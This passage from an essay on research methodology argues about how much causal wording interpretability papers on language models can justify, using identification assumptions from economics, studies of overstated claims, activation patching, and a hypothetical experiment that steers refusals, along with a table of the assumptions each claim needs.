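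Depending on how coding disagreements were settled, 19 or 26 papers substituted validation for identification. The stricter count includes all six papers on sparse autoencoders but only two of the seven on activation patching, where researchers have argued openly about illusions. Lin and Liu think the low agreement about assumptions supports their case, since a clear statement would be easy to recognise. Vague coding rules or uninformative abstracts could explain it equally well.

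Joshi and colleagues' pilot study of 50 papers instead examined wording, comparing each claim's level on the ladder of causal questions with the level of the method behind it. Of the 185 claims with usable scores, 99 were worded above the level of their method, 76 by one level and 23 by two. That is 53.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 44 to 63. Such overstatement was as common in the body of the papers as in the abstracts, so a lack of space does not explain it. It was most common in papers that set out to discover circuits and least common in applied work.

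This result depends heavily on the scoring rules, which put "encodes" on the highest level, so a paper that uses the word to mean only "a probe can read this off" is scored two levels too high. The language models that made the ratings agreed only moderately on the size of the gap (0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement). Joshi and colleagues say that the figure measures how readers could take the wording, not how often the findings are wrong. Their sample and those of Lin and Liu contain no papers from economics or medicine, so we can't tell from these studies whether other fields do better.

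### What is left to identify after an intervention

One objection to borrowing the rule is that researchers who can set any activation to any value may not need identification assumptions. Economists need them mainly because they can't assign people to jobs, schools or recessions at will.

The narrowest claims need no identification strategy beyond the experiment itself. One example is "Adding this multiple of F after layer 12 raised refusals on these 200 prompts from 4 to 170." This claim has a clear meaning, and anyone with the model can check it, so Lin and Liu go too far when they say that a causal claim has no meaning without the conditions that identify it from observable data.

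Claims about the feature, rather than the edit, again require assumptions. A researcher can control or know the source of a change perfectly and still be wrong about the route by which it affects the outcome. The economist wants to know the effect of the training course, and uses the draw for places because it changes who attends. If winning the draw also makes people more confident at interviews, the £2,000 includes the effect of that confidence. In the same way, a researcher uses a patch to learn about the signal a network normally sends. In the three-value network, patching the blend of h1 and h2 changed the output through h2, although the normal signal travels through h3.

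The network researcher can freeze h2 and see whether the effect disappears, whereas the economist may never be able to measure confidence and hold it fixed, and so has to argue that its effect is small. Network researchers can therefore often test their assumptions about pathways, and a paper should report the results where it can.

| Claim | What it assumes | Can more runs of the model settle it? |
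|---|---|---|
| This edit raised refusals on these prompts | The count of refusals is right | Yes |
| The effect travels through the pathway that the model normally uses | The edit does not activate another route | Largely, by freezing other routes |
| F stands for harmfulness | The label fits, and no rival label fits as well | Only in part, because people have to define harmfulness |
| Users' prompts will respond in the same way | They resemble the tested prompts in the ways that matter | Only with a sample of those prompts |
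| The next model will respond in the same way | It has a counterpart of F that does the same job | No, this takes runs of the next model |

A disclosure for the hypothetical steering paper could therefore be short. It would state that the claim is causal and concerns one fixed addition to the activations on 200 harmless requests. It would also list the assumption that the new replies are real refusals, and how often independent readers agreed. If the paper also claimed that the model uses F when it refuses without steering, the disclosure would have to add that steering cannot establish this, and report an experiment within F's ordinary range. Readers could reject this second claim and still accept the first.
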